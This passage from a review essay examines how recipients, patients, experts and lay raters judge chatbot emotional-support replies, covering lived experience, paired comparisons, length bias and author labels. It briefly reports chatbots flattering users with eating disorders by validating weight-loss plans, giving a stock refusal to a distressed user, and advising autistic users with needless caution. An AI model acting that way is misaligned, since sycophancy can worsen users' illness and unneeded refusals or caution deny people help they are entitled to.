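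This counts against the idea that people need lived experience to know what helps. But the categories were broad, and many people know to let a grieving person talk. A rater choosing between two warm, well-written replies has to make finer distinctions. Fewer people may know what helps in less familiar situations, such as living with psychosis.

### What lived experience may still add

People with lived experience may know which remarks are useless or insulting. A new mother has probably heard "sleep when the baby sleeps" many times, and may find it maddening if she also has a toddler. A rater without children might see it as kind, practical advice. Knowing this doesn't require skill at reading a stranger's feelings, so tests of empathic accuracy wouldn't measure it. A developer could easily pass this knowledge on by asking a group of mothers to list such remarks and adding the list to the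 instructions for all raters.

Support may also be more comforting when the recipient knows that the other person has been through the same thing, and someone without that experience can't provide this comfort. Lehman and colleagues' bereaved participants valued contact with someone in a similar position, and Hodges and colleagues' speakers perceived more empathy from women with closer experience. A chatbot that told a mother "I remember those nights" would be making a false claim, though the same words would be comforting from another mother. Raters who don't know that a model wrote the reply might credit it with experience it doesn't have.

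Lived experience may matter most in deciding what a good reply should do. Neither reply to the woman who missed the lunch asks whether someone else could take the baby tonight. A rater comparing the two for warmth has no reason to notice this omission, but a parent might think it the most important question and mark both replies down. An empathic accuracy test can't detect this contribution, because the researchers decide in advance what participants will judge. Ratings of chatbots by affected groups could reveal it if the raters can say what is missing as well as give a score.

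To find out whether experienced raters are also better at choosing between replies, researchers would need recipients to rank several replies to their own messages. Raters with and without similar experience would rank the same replies, and the researchers would compare each group's rankings with the recipients'. They should establish each rater's experience beforehand from facts such as whether the rater has a child, because people who misread a message may wrongly believe they have been through the same thing.

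## Ratings by recipients and by people with lived experience

Researchers can involve people in difficulty in several ways and learn something different from each. They could ask the woman who missed her mother's birthday lunch to score the replies she received. They could ask other mothers of small babies to score those replies, or interview a group of mothers about the advice chatbots give to people like them.

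Only the woman herself can report how a reply made her feel. The other mothers are third-party raters, and the experiments on similar experience give little reason to expect them to guess her feelings better than anyone else. Interviews can reveal problems that no rating form covers, but they give only a rough idea of how common those problems are. A study might describe any of these as the patient's or user's perspective, so readers have to check who wrote the message and who judged the reply.

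### Replies to people's own histories

In *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment*, Vowels, Vohra and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate replies to accounts of their own past crises. They recruited 180 people through Prolific who had experienced suicidal thoughts or self-harm, violence from a partner, or substance misuse. Each person answered a long questionnaire about what had happened, and the researchers turned the answers into anonymous case descriptions. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, both since superseded, responded to each description with suggested actions, a supportive message and follow-up questions. Later, 111 of the participants returned, and each read their own case description and one model's response to it.

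| | Suicidality or self-harm | Partner violence | Substance misuse | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the case description (1–5) | 3.14 | 3.44 | 2.94 | 3.16 |
| Quality of the response (1–5) | 3.75 | 3.69 | 3.69 | 3.70 |
| Empathy of the response (1–5) | 3.83 | 4.08 | 3.70 | 3.85 |
| Would have felt understood and supported | 63.9% | 74.4% | 75.8% | 70.6% |
| Agreed with the suggested actions | 86.1% | 89.7% | 82.9% | 86.5% |

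Most people scored the responses well, but about three in ten did not think the message would have made them feel understood. Some of them called the responses generic or robotic. Others said that a chatbot could not understand their situation, objecting to who wrote the response rather than to its wording. GPT-4's judgment of how serious the risk was agreed with the person's own rating in 84% of the original 180 cases, but judging the risk correctly did not guarantee that people felt understood.

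These participants were recipients only in a loose sense, because none of them had written a message to a model. The researchers' descriptions read like clinic notes, and participants rated their accuracy lower than they rated the models on any measure. A response could therefore fit a participant poorly because the description it was based on was inaccurate. Participants also had to say how they would have felt at a time in the past, which might have come to seem less difficult since.

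Vowels and colleagues found no significant difference between the two models and suggest that people saw them as similarly effective. But they compared the models separately for each type of crisis, with only about 18 people rating each model. A comparison that small could easily miss a difference of less than about one point on the five-point scale.

### Scores from people's own conversations

The participants in *SENSE-7* did write their own messages. Over about four weeks, 109 employees of a large technology company talked to a chatbot whenever they wanted help. The researchers assigned each person one of four chatbots, all based on models that are several generations old. After each conversation, participants rated every reply, and then the conversation as a whole, on seven aspects of empathy, including whether the chatbot understood their feelings and remembered what they had told it.

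Most of the 695 conversations had little to do with distress. Information tasks, such as help with writing, made up 44% of them, and personal issues made up 30%. Participants considered empathy relevant to fewer than half of the replies.

In the study, the chatbot, the topic, the person's attitudes and mood, and whether any reply had gone badly together accounted for 29% of the variance in overall ratings. Other stable differences between participants accounted for another 20%. Since each person used only one chatbot, that 20% could reflect how generously people rate in general or how much they liked their particular chatbot.

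The effect of context is clearer in participants' comments than in their scores. People wanted more empathy when they brought a personal issue, but the topic did not reliably affect the ratings they gave afterwards. One participant typed "simple steps to adopt", meaning steps towards a kind but firm style of leadership, and the chatbot took the question to be about adopting a child. The same person marked a chatbot down for not offering videos, which they had never asked for. A third-party rater who read only the transcript could not have known that the participant wanted videos.

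Conversations with at least one poor reply received overall ratings 0.66 points lower than other conversations, after adjustment for the other measurements. The researchers treat this as the damage a single bad reply can do. But the group includes conversations with several poor replies, so 0.66 is probably too high for just one. A participant who was already irritated might also have marked down both the reply and the conversation. Even so, ratings of single replies can't measure this kind of damage, which may matter a good deal to someone who talks to a chatbot for half an hour.

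The researchers also had GPT-4o read 672 of the conversations and predict how much empathy the user had reported, on five levels. Its predictions were exactly right 48.7% of the time and within one level 96% of the time. The users' own ratings show how little these figures mean:

| Level reported by users | Conversations |
|---|---|
| Very poor | 5 |
| Poor | 15 |
| Neutral | 48 |
| Good | 290 |
| Very good | 314 |

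A judge that always answered "very good" would have been exactly right 47% of the time, and one that always answered "good" would have been within one level for 652 of the 672 conversations (97%). GPT-4o ranked the conversations better than chance (a rank correlation of 0.37), so a transcript gives some indication of how the user felt. A newer model might do better, but it would still have to guess at wishes the user didn't type.

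### What patients remember of real use

People in treatment rate chatbots less favorably. Diel, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, surveyed 812 patients on their first visit to a psychotherapy clinic in Germany, and 245 of them had consulted a chatbot about their mental health. Those who rated the experience gave an average of 54 out of 100 for feeling emotionally understood. Their experiences varied widely, with a standard deviation of 29, about the same as for numbers drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 100. Of the 121 patients who had used a chatbot in what they considered a personal crisis, 82 said it had not helped.

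These results may differ from Vowels and colleagues' in large part because of who answered. People whose chatbot had helped them enough might never have come to the clinic. The patients were also remembering real conversations, whereas Vowels and colleagues' participants had just read a response to a tidy summary of their case. The question about crises allowed only "helpful" or "not helpful", so patients could not report that a chatbot had helped a little.

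### Patients as third-party raters

*Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares GPT-4's replies to cancer patients with those of 17 oncologists in China, using 4,257 online exchanges. Three other oncologists and a panel of 20 people in treatment for cancer rated both sets of replies. The patients' messages were medical rather than requests for emotional support, but both groups rated the replies for empathy. The table shows how often the raters chose one of the top two of five grades.

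| Subject of the message | Raters | Physicians' replies | GPT-4's replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptoms or test results | Oncologists | 6% | 76% |
| Symptoms or test results | Patients | 62% | 57% |
| Treatment decisions | Oncologists | 30% | 47% |
| Treatment decisions | Patients | 70% | 17% |

Bai and colleagues conclude that oncologists and patients reached opposite verdicts. They clearly did on treatment decisions, but on symptoms and test results the patients only slightly preferred the physicians. On those two topics, the groups disagreed mostly about the physicians' replies. Patients rated most of these replies highly for empathy, while oncologists rated hardly any of them highly.

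The oncologists may have credited GPT-4 for the reassurance and lifestyle advice it added. Bai and colleagues suggest that patients found its long replies confusing. Patients may also have taken a doctor's short, definite answer as a sign of care. Trust probably affected the ratings too, because patients rated only 51% of GPT-4's replies about treatment as at least moderately trustworthy, compared with 93% of the physicians'. The physicians also already knew many of the patients, so they could draw on facts that the messages left out.

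Two patients rated each exchange, and the researchers averaged their scores without reporting how closely they agreed. The researchers invited 76 people to join the panel, and 20 volunteered. Those 20 volunteers are a weak basis for claims about cancer patients in general, however many exchanges they read.

An earlier German study, *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?* (Armbruster, Bussmann and colleagues, 2024), found the opposite preference. In it, 64 patients and 15 physicians rated answers to 100 questions from an online medical forum. For empathy, the patients gave ChatGPT an average of 4.18 out of 5 and the forum's experts 2.70. The physicians' averages were 4.49 and 3.07. One likely reason for the difference is that the forum's experts were answering strangers, while many of the Chinese oncologists were answering their own patients.

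The German patients also had no particular experience of most of the problems they read about, so they were in effect lay raters on those questions. Each set of questions covered five specialties, so someone in hospital with a broken leg might rate an answer about a child's ear infection.

At least one physician considered 16 of ChatGPT's 100 answers potentially harmful, and patients rated these answers as highly as the others. This doesn't establish Armbruster and colleagues' conclusion that patients cannot recognise the danger by themselves. For 15 of the 16 answers, the other two physicians who checked them saw no potential harm. The patients also rated only empathy and whether the answer would have helped them, not harm. As with endorsement in Chi and colleagues' study, a good score for helpfulness doesn't rule out a problem that raters weren't asked about.

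### Experience of therapy

Having been in therapy is another kind of lived experience that could affect how people rate support. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2025) showed 150 US adults questions from a public advice site, each with one answer from a licensed therapist and one from a language model. Participants generally scored the models' answers higher. About 70% of participants had been in therapy, so the researchers could test whether this experience changed the gap in scores.

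Compared with people who had never been in therapy, those with less than a year of it had about a fifth of the odds of giving a result more favourable to ChatGPT. People with longer experience also had lower odds, but those differences could be due to chance. The effect of less than a year in therapy did not appear for Gemini. People with more than ten years of therapy were unusually favourable to Llama, although only nine participants had that much experience.

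Therapy may therefore change what people look for in an answer, but these results show no consistent direction. They also can't show whether therapy makes someone a better judge, because the people who posted the questions never rated the answers. A person who left therapy after three sessions may or may not have learned what good support sounds like.

About three-quarters of the participants said they would rather take their own mental health questions to a human therapist than to a model. Many of them must have scored the models' answers higher and still preferred a therapist for themselves, so people's ratings of answers to someone else's questions are a poor guide to where they would go for help.

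### Disagreement among autistic users

*Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (Wohn, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) compared the advice six language models gave on everyday choices with and without a statement that the user was autistic. The statement generally made the models more cautious. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, recommended declining social invitations 74% of the time with the statement and 16% without it. The researchers then discussed examples of the advice with 11 autistic adults.

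The participants disagreed about whether this caution was good. One was furious that a model had discouraged a user from asking someone out, while another thought the advice made some sense. One welcomed caution as protection against burnout, while another summed up its message as "Hold back, blend in, conceal, don't feel." Some approved of cautious advice in one situation and found it patronising in another.

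Their judgements also depended on how the advice was presented. One participant looked at a chart of the models' recommendations and assumed the reasoning behind them was condescending. After reading an explanation that focused on the user's comfort, the participant took a more favourable view, although the recommendations were the same. A persuasive explanation could presumably improve the rating of bad advice too.

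A developer who consulted only one of these people might adopt a rule that others in the group would reject. Interviewing eleven is much better but can still miss a common objection. If one autistic person in ten objects to some feature of a reply, the chance that a random group of 11 includes no one who objects is 0.9¹¹, or about 31%. Reducing that chance to below 5% would take 29 people.

Wohn and colleagues also describe a study by Jang and colleagues in which autistic participants asked for advice about communication at work. The participants preferred a chatbot to a person working with the researchers for its structured answers, "earnest" tone and convenience. But practitioners who assessed the chatbot's advice thought that it could be misleading or harmful and that it often seemed to reflect a non-autistic point of view. Some of the participants also complained that the chatbot jumped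 to wrong conclusions about them.

The participants and the practitioners may both be right, because people can like advice that turns out badly when they follow it at work. The participants' preference also depends on how well the confederate gave advice, so it doesn't show that autistic people would prefer a chatbot to a skilled adviser.

### Generic advice and LGBTQ+ users

Ma, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Experience of LGBTQ+ People Using Large Language Model Based Chatbots*, interviewed 18 LGBTQ+ people and 13 others, all of whom used chatbots at least weekly. Several LGBTQ+ participants had found comfort in them. One, who had come out to friends and parents and got a bad reaction, asked a chatbot whether it was normal to be gay and was encouraged by the answer. But participants wanted different things from these conversations. One sometimes just wanted the feeling of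 telling someone, while another wanted help understanding their emotions and deciding what to do next.

The main complaint was that replies were too general to fit the person's circumstances. Ma and colleagues warn that someone with unsupportive parents could come to harm by following a chatbot's standard advice about coming out. One woman had rehearsed coming out to her brother with a chatbot playing his part. The real conversation went as well as the rehearsal, but she said "I was lucky" and thought it had been risky to expect that.

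These interviews don't show that generic advice is a bigger problem for LGBTQ+ users than for other people. The researchers asked only the LGBTQ+ participants how well chatbots dealt with their identity, and people in other studies made much the same complaint. A participant in *SENSE-7* who was in conflict with a close friend, for example, received "a general answer to what was a personal question". Ma and colleagues also recruited regular users through online forums about chatbots, so the interviews left out people who had stopped using chatbots out of irritation.

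### What a high score can mean

Recipients in *SENSE-7* were generous too, rating 90% of the conversations good or very good. Patients in Diel and colleagues' study, however, gave average scores near the middle of the scale for trust and for feeling understood. Generosity seems to depend on who is answering and when, so a developer probably can't correct for it by adjusting all recipients' ratings by the same amount.

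A recipient may also give a high score because a reply agrees with her, even if following it would harm her. In Diel and colleagues' study, some patients with eating disorders used chatbots to count calories or plan weight loss. They might well call the answers useful even if the answers made their illness worse. One patient noticed that the chatbot "likes to validate whatever I said before".

The person who asked whether it was normal to be gay, however, needed a plain yes. The score is the same in both cases, so someone has to read the conversation to tell them apart.

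Most recipients in these studies also had nothing to compare a reply with. Vowels and colleagues showed each person one model's response, and each participant in *SENSE-7* used the same chatbot throughout. The woman who missed the lunch might give the siding reply 5 out of 5, even if she would have preferred the questioning reply had she seen it. Without an alternative, people probably judge a reply partly by what they expect from a chatbot. Those expectations may rise as models improve, so replies that averaged 4 in 2024 and replies that average 4 today may not be equally good.

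### Asking people in distress for ratings

People's reactions to support matter most when they are in serious trouble, but that is also when researchers have the most reason not to ask. Vowels and colleagues excluded anyone currently at risk and gave them a list of crisis services. When they tested a complete chatbot, research assistants played the clients. These precautions are sensible, but someone in danger may react to a reply very differently from someone looking back on past trouble or playing a role.

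People also disclose distress in studies that aren't designed to elicit it. The participants in *SENSE-7* were office workers who could bring any task they liked. One described sadness and possible depression. Another wrote about feeling guilty for suing their sister and received a stock message saying that the chatbot couldn't help. Any study that lets people write freely to a chatbot needs someone who can follow up on messages like these and a way to protect what people disclose. *SENSE-7* left 23 conversations out of its shared data because they could not be properly anonymised.

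Diel and colleagues' approach was safer. They asked patients about past conversations, so the study did not expose anyone to a new reply. A clinician then assessed every patient, including for suicidal thoughts, and arranged further care where necessary. But the scores depend on patients' memories and don't refer to particular replies that the researchers could examine.

Rating replies to other people can also be a burden. Each of the 20 unpaid cancer patients on Bai and colleagues' panel had to rate the replies in about 426 exchanges within two months. That is a lot of other people's bad news to read during one's own treatment, and tired raters are likely to be less careful. The people who had written the messages also had a stake in the study, but the hospital waived the requirement for their consent. The oncologists had removed identifying details first.

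Recipients could compare several replies to their own message, which most of these studies don't let them do, but some of those replies may be bad. The risk is small for a message like the one about the birthday lunch. For a message about suicide, clinicians could first remove any unsafe replies and let the recipient choose among the rest. Because the recipient would never see the most dangerous replies, a developer would have to rely on clinicians to judge them, perhaps together with people who are safely past a similar crisis.

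## Blind ratings and paired comparisons

A rater who sees one reply has to judge it against their own idea of a good reply. In a paired comparison, the rater sees two replies to the same message and picks the better one. Researchers often make these comparisons blind by hiding who or what wrote each reply.

### What pairing and blinding remove

Comparing replies in pairs removes differences in how people use a scale, because a generous rater and a strict one can still pick the same reply. The psychiatrist in Jafari and colleagues' study who gave 92% of replies a 2 for boundaries would have had to choose the better of two replies or call them a tie.

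Paired comparisons don't record how good each reply is, as a rating scale would. If both replies are bad, the rater's choice shows only which one they preferred. It also doesn't show what they liked about it, so it can miss endorsement, as helpfulness ratings did in Chi and colleagues' study.

Paired comparison only works if the same person sees both replies. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* used each reply's median empathy rating and labelled the higher-rated reply in a pair as the more empathetic. If different people rate the two replies, one can win because its raters were more lenient. The median also doesn't show how many people would have chosen the other reply.

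Blinding keeps raters' beliefs about a reply's author from affecting their ratings. *CARE* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) unintentionally shows why this matters. The paper's model, also called CARE, reasons about a person's situation before it replies. In one example, someone who has lost a job feels like an outcast and suspects that people were talking about them. Zhu and colleagues, who knew which reply came from their own model, criticise the original human reply for playing down the worry. They praise CARE's reply for challenging a distorted belief, though it is almost the same, including the slip "would have spoke up".

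### From choices to scores

The Bradley–Terry model turns many such choices into one score for each competitor. If model A has the score a and model B has the score b, then:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

The chance that a rater chooses one model over the other depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores give each model a 50% chance, a lead of 0.405 gives the higher-scoring model a 60% chance, and a lead of 1 gives it 73%. Researchers pick the scores that make the observed choices most probable.

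Leads also add up, so if A leads B by 0.405 and B leads C by 0.405, A should beat C about 69% of the time, even if nobody has compared A with C. This is useful when there are too many models to test every pair, but it assumes that a single ranking can describe everyone's choices.

Lay people's choices in Kumar and colleagues' study fit this pattern. They chose between pairs of conversations that a model judge had scored, and the odds that they chose the higher-scoring one rose by 15% with each extra point between the two scores.

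*HEART* (2026) used the Bradley–Terry model to rank 16 language models alongside human writers on 300 emotional support dialogues. Its results table gives Elo-style ratings, like those used in chess. GPT-5 came first with 1,612, and the best human writer had 1,510. On the chess scale, GPT-5's rating would mean winning about 66% of its comparisons with the other entrants, but the same table lists its overall win rate as 85.9%. The table may use a different scale or combine different sets of judgements, so readers can't safely convert the gap between two ratings into a chance of winning.

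### What a 60% win rate hides

Suppose 100 people each compare one reply from model A with one from model B, and 60 of them choose A. At least three quite different situations would produce this result:

1. Everyone leans slightly towards A and has a 60% chance of choosing it each time.
2. Tastes are split, so 60% of people always choose A and 40% always choose B.
3. Everyone agrees about each message, but A writes the better reply to only 60% of messages.

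The Bradley–Terry model gives A the same lead of 0.405 in all three. More judgements can tell them apart:

| Situation | One rater picks the same model for two different messages | Two raters pick the same model for one message |
|---|---|---|
| Slight lean | 52% | 52% |
| Split tastes | 100% | 52% |
| Different messages | 52% | 100% |

The 52% is the chance that two independent choices match (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Only repeated judgements by the same rater can distinguish a slight lean from split tastes. If each person made ten choices, almost everyone with a slight lean would choose A between three and nine times, while people with fixed tastes would choose it ten times or never. Several raters must judge each message to identify the third situation.

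The right decision depends on which situation produced the win rate. If everyone slightly prefers A, a developer can replace B with A and expect a small improvement for everyone. If 60% of users prefer A and 40% prefer B, replacing B gives 40% of users a model they like less, so it would be better to let people choose. If the preference depends on the message, the developer should find out which messages B handles better. Since people differ so much in whom they find supportive, a developer should check for split tastes before acting on a win rate.

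### Small panels and ties

In *Muffin*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024) ran a typical early test. They retrained existing support models to make them less likely to write replies that an AI judge classifies as unhelpful. For each of three models, four annotators compared 100 pairs of replies from the original and retrained versions, in random order. They judged fluency, comfort, suggestions, how well the reply identified the problem, and overall helpfulness. The researchers suggested that annotators imagine themselves as the help-seeker, although such instructions did not make people more accurate in the experiments on perspective-taking. Agreement between annotators was 0.39 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters.

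Zhu and colleagues used three raters with PhD-level expertise in psychology and 100 test cases. The raters preferred CARE 84% of the time to a model trained on the same conversations without the added reasoning, and 91% and 68% of the time to two models trained on larger datasets. Agreement between the raters, measured by kappa, was 0.68.

The psychologists' training may explain their higher agreement, but they may also have had an easier task. The annotators in *Muffin* compared a model with a lightly retrained version of itself, so many pairs were probably close. Two of CARE's three opponents lost more than four-fifths of their comparisons. When most votes go one way, raters often agree by chance, so by a rough calculation a kappa of 0.68 means that two raters gave the same answer about nine times in ten. Lay raters might do as well on such one-sided pairs. To measure the effect of training,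 researchers would need both groups to judge the same pairs.

Panels have not grown much since. In *FACES* (2026), two PhD students and a lecturer compared two models' replies on 750 test items. With that many items, the study can estimate precisely what these three people prefer, but it is weak evidence of what other people prefer. Suppose 60% of people always prefer model A and 40% always prefer model B. A random panel of three will then have a majority for B about 35% of the time, and that majority will choose B on every item.

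Researchers also have to decide what to do with ties. In *Muffin*, a reply won if two annotators preferred it and the other two called a tie. If the model won every pair this way, its win rate would be 100% even though half the votes were ties. *HEART* compared models' replies with human ones, and raters chose the model's reply in 46.8% of comparisons, the human's in 35.8% and called a tie in 17.4%. The models' win rate is 47% of all comparisons, 57% if ties are left out, or 55.5% if each tie counts as half a win.

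The choice of pairs can also inflate a win rate. In a second test, Wang, Xu and colleagues used their method to correct replies from GPT-3.5, and annotators preferred the corrected version 62% to 8%, with 30% ties. But the method had changed only 20 to 30% of replies, and the annotators saw only those. Across all messages, they would have preferred the corrected version about 12 to 19% of the time and the original about 2%.

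### The pull of longer replies

Raters often prefer longer replies. Bai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Emotional Supporters often Use Multiple Strategies in a Single Turn*, asked six people with a background in psychology to score 150 replies to people in distress. Replies from the model DeepSeek-R1 averaged 5.60 out of 7 overall, compared with 4.42 for those from human supporters. The raters said they tended to give higher scores to replies that looked long and comprehensive. The researchers accept that this may have exaggerated the models' advantage, since models generally write more.

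A longer reply can also be better because it has room to respond to more of what the person wrote. A two-line answer to a painful message may seem curt. It is hard to separate these benefits from raters' liking for length itself.

Researchers can make the replies equally long. In *Putting ChatGPT’s Medical Advice to the (Turing) Test*, Nov, Singh and Mann (2023) asked the chatbot to use about as many words as the human had. This makes the comparison of wording fairer, but a developer whose chatbot normally writes long replies will learn less about the replies its users get.

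Another approach is to add length to the Bradley–Terry model:

log odds that A wins = (a − b) + c × (extra words in A's reply)

If c is 0.005 and A's reply is 80 words longer, length adds 0.4 to the log odds that A wins. That alone would give A a win rate of about 60% against an equally good model. But adjusting for length also removes the effect of anything that goes with it, including useful detail. An experiment that added empty sentences to some replies would show more directly whether raters reward padding.

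Length can also reveal whether a chatbot or a person wrote an answer. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025), three doctors compared ChatGPT's answers to 70 questions about medication with answers from a hospital's drug information service. The researchers removed phrases such as "I am an artificial intelligence" and put the answers in random order, but the raters still recognised the chatbot's answers at least 98.6% of the time. ChatGPT's answers had a median of 186 words, compared with 77 for the hospital service's.

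These raters preferred the physicians' answers and found fewer factual errors in them. Their preference may have been fair, but they knew the author nearly every time, so the blinding does little to rule out bias. Raters may find it harder to recognise who wrote an emotional support reply than who wrote drug advice. Researchers can easily check this by asking raters to guess the author after scoring the replies.

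### Chatbots against people

In the best-known comparison of this kind, Ayers and colleagues (2023) took 195 medical questions from a Reddit forum where verified doctors answer. Clinicians compared the doctors' answers with ChatGPT's without knowing which was which, and preferred ChatGPT's in 78.6% of 585 judgements. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (Richter, Buszello and colleagues, 2026) reports that the clinicians rated 45.1% of ChatGPT's answers as empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the doctors'. ChatGPT's answers averaged 211 words and the doctors' 52.

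The doctors were volunteers answering strangers, perhaps between other tasks, so the result is weak evidence of how doctors write to their own patients. Richter and colleagues combined four later or similar studies and found that empathy ratings favoured AI by about one standard deviation (plausible range 0.44 to 1.60). However, one of the studies they reviewed found no difference between ChatGPT and specialists in bowel disease, and ChatGPT did worse in that study's longer exchanges.

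Another study, on questions about autism, let raters choose among three answers. They picked the physician's 46.9% of the time, ChatGPT's 34.9% and the Chinese chatbot ERNIE Bot's about 18%. The usual extension of the Bradley–Terry model to three options assumes that removing one doesn't change the ratio between the others, so without ERNIE Bot, physicians would beat ChatGPT 57% of the time. But if raters chose ERNIE Bot because they liked how chatbots write, their votes would go to ChatGPT, which would win by about 53% to 47%.

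In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) used better human writers. In four experiments, 556 people read short accounts of good and bad experiences, each with one reply from a person and one from GPT-4. They rated both replies for compassion and chose the one that better addressed the experience. Some human replies came from the five most compassionate of ten online writers, and others came from volunteers trained to answer a crisis line in Toronto.

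In two of the experiments, the researchers hid the authors from half of the participants and named them for the rest:

| Human writers | Chose GPT-4's reply, authors hidden | Chose GPT-4's reply, authors named |
|---|---|---|
| Selected online writers | 68% | 57% |
| Crisis-line volunteers | 74% | 62% |

Telling raters who wrote each reply cut GPT-4's share of preferences by 11 or 12 points, but they still preferred its replies overall. The crisis-line result reflects less badly on the volunteers than it seems to, because they normally talk to callers by phone. Here they wrote one reply to a short account and could not ask questions or hear the person's voice.

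Each participant chose ten times, so the results also help to show whether participants shared a slight preference for GPT-4 or differed in their tastes. If everyone had the same 68% chance of choosing GPT-4, the share of choices that went to it would have varied between participants with a standard deviation of about 0.15. The actual standard deviation was 0.22, so tastes evidently differed, but not nearly enough to divide participants into one group that always chose GPT-4 and another that never did.

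### Separating the author from the label

A comparison of labelled replies mixes the effect of the text with the effect of the label. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, separated the two effects by sometimes naming the wrong author. They used 65 questions from Ayers and colleagues' study. Each participant imagined being the patient and read one question with one answer, written by either a doctor or ChatGPT. They told some participants that a doctor had written the answer and others that a chatbot had. The table shows average ratings of empathy, from 1 to 5.

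| | Told a doctor wrote it | Told a chatbot wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor wrote it | 2.58 | 2.33 |
| ChatGPT wrote it | 3.65 | 3.30 |

Raters scored ChatGPT's text about one point higher than doctors' text, whichever author the label named. Labeling a text as a doctor's raised its rating by about 0.3 points, whoever had written it. When the labels were truthful, ChatGPT's text scored 0.72 points higher than the doctors' (3.30 against 2.58).

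Research assistants who didn't know who had written each answer also coded the wording. They found more validation of feelings in ChatGPT's answers and more signs of listening to the particular person. The largest difference was in how rushed the answers seemed. On a scale from 1 to 3, the doctors' answers averaged 2.42 and ChatGPT's averaged 1.11. Part of ChatGPT's advantage may therefore come from the time pressure on doctors, who have other patients to see.

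The estimated effect of the label is less certain than the estimated effect of the text. Of 2,484 recruits, Ruben and colleagues kept the 1,454 who passed an attention check, summarised the question accurately and remembered the stated author. This left 978 people who had been told the author was a doctor and 476 who had been told it was a chatbot. If the groups started out equal, many more people failed the checks in the chatbot group, and those who passed may have been unusual. This is less of a problem for the comparison between texts because, within each label, similar numbers of people were left for each text.

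The AI label also lowered ratings in other experiments, including Yin, Jia and Wakslak's with recipients. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people rated advice 0.27 standard deviations more empathic when it was labeled "human" than when it was labeled "AI". The label "human + AI" lowered ratings just as much as "AI". Neither label changed how easy the advice seemed to understand, so people did not rate it lower on everything.

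### Choosing a person anyway

In all the studies above, researchers decided what people would read. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, instead let participants choose whether a person or an AI would reply to them. In the first three studies, participants imagined themselves in situations such as a father's death, and each time chose between a deck of cards marked "HUMAN" and one marked "AI". They then read and rated a reply that really came from that source. In the fourth, participants described six situations from their own lives, chose a source for each, and later received replies to one or two.

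The last column shows how much higher participants rated the AI replies for making them feel heard, on a seven-point scale. For the first study, it shows a combined quality rating.

| Study | Participants | Human writers | Chose a human | AI's lead in ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 | Five research assistants | 57.1% | 0.89 |
| 2 | 196 | Five research assistants | 57.8% | 0.84 |
| 3 | 195 | Selected writers and crisis-line volunteers | 62.1% | 0.21 |
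| 4 | 148 | Strangers recruited online | 58.4% | 0.26 |

Wenger and colleagues call this a paradox. The contrast is especially clear in the third study, which took its replies from Ovsyannikova and colleagues' experiments. When participants in those experiments were told who had written each reply, 57 to 62% of their choices favoured GPT-4's, while 62% of choices in Wenger and colleagues' study favoured a human. But the two groups answered different questions. Ovsyannikova and colleagues' participants read both replies and judged which better suited someone else's experience, whereas Wenger and colleagues' participants chose whom they wanted to hear from before reading anything.

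People may have chosen a human because they expected a better reply, or because they wanted a person's attention even if the wording was worse. The overall percentages are consistent with both explanations. A fall in human choices over the 20 rounds would support the first, because participants who mainly cared about quality should have switched to the AI deck as they found its replies better.

The ratings are also hard to compare because participants rated only replies from sources they had chosen. In the fourth study, the AI and human replies therefore addressed different situations. Someone might turn to an AI for a problem at work and to a person for a bereavement, which is harder to respond to well. That could account for some of the small difference in ratings.

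Repeated choices again show how preferences vary between people, which the averages hide. In the second study, 69% of participants chose humans more often than AI, 14% chose them equally often and 16% chose AI more often. If every participant had the same 57.8% chance of choosing a human each time, the expected figures would be 69%, 14% and 18%. The results therefore look like a slight preference for humans that everyone shares. But people choosing between two decks 20 times may try both out of curiosity, which would hide firm preferences. When participants chose for situations in their own lives, stable differences between people accounted for more of the variance (an ICC of 0.15, compared with 0.01), and 26% chose AI more often than humans.

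### Is the author part of the support?

If a rating is meant to measure what a reply contains, such as whether it blames the sister, knowing who wrote the reply can only distort the rating. Zhu and colleagues' opposite verdicts on two nearly identical replies would then be a mistake that blinding would have prevented. Blinding also has no drawback when a developer compares two models, because users will know they are talking to a chatbot either way.

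Perceived support is different, because a recipient may reasonably care who is speaking. In Penn State's *Q&A* (2026), Wenger describes psychologist Anat Perry's argument that empathy from a person matters partly because the effort it takes shows recipients that they are important. Cameron adds that people might accept less well-expressed empathy from a close friend because of the relationship. On this view, someone who feels less comforted after learning that a chatbot wrote the reply is responding sensibly to a relevant fact. A blind test measures how the reply would affect someone who didn't know its origin. The highest empathy rating in Ruben and colleagues' study, 3.65, came from people whom the researchers had misled about who wrote the reply.

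Some of the evidence fits poorly with the argument about effort. Wenger and colleagues' participants thought the AI had put more effort into its replies than the humans had, even though they knew which replies came from the AI. They may have answered as if the AI were a person, so this is only weak evidence against Perry. The argument also doesn't easily explain the penalty for "human + AI" advice, since a person had supposedly worked on it. Ovsyannikova and colleagues suggest that dislike of the label may fade as people get used to chatbots. If it does, some of that dislike probably came from unfamiliarity rather than a settled view about what support requires.

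These experiments can measure the effect of a label but not whether people are right to care about it. A developer can choose a study design without settling that question. People who use a chatbot generally know what it is, so ratings with the true author named are a better guide to how supported they will feel. Blind ratings are better for judging the text itself. Ovsyannikova and colleagues collected both by dividing their participants into two groups, which adds little to the cost of a study.

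A human reply may also be the wrong comparison. Wenger suggests that AI empathy may be most valuable when no person is available. The woman who missed the lunch may have only a chatbot to turn to at three in the morning, but none of these experiments included a group that received no reply.

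## Follow-up studies: do ratings predict benefit?

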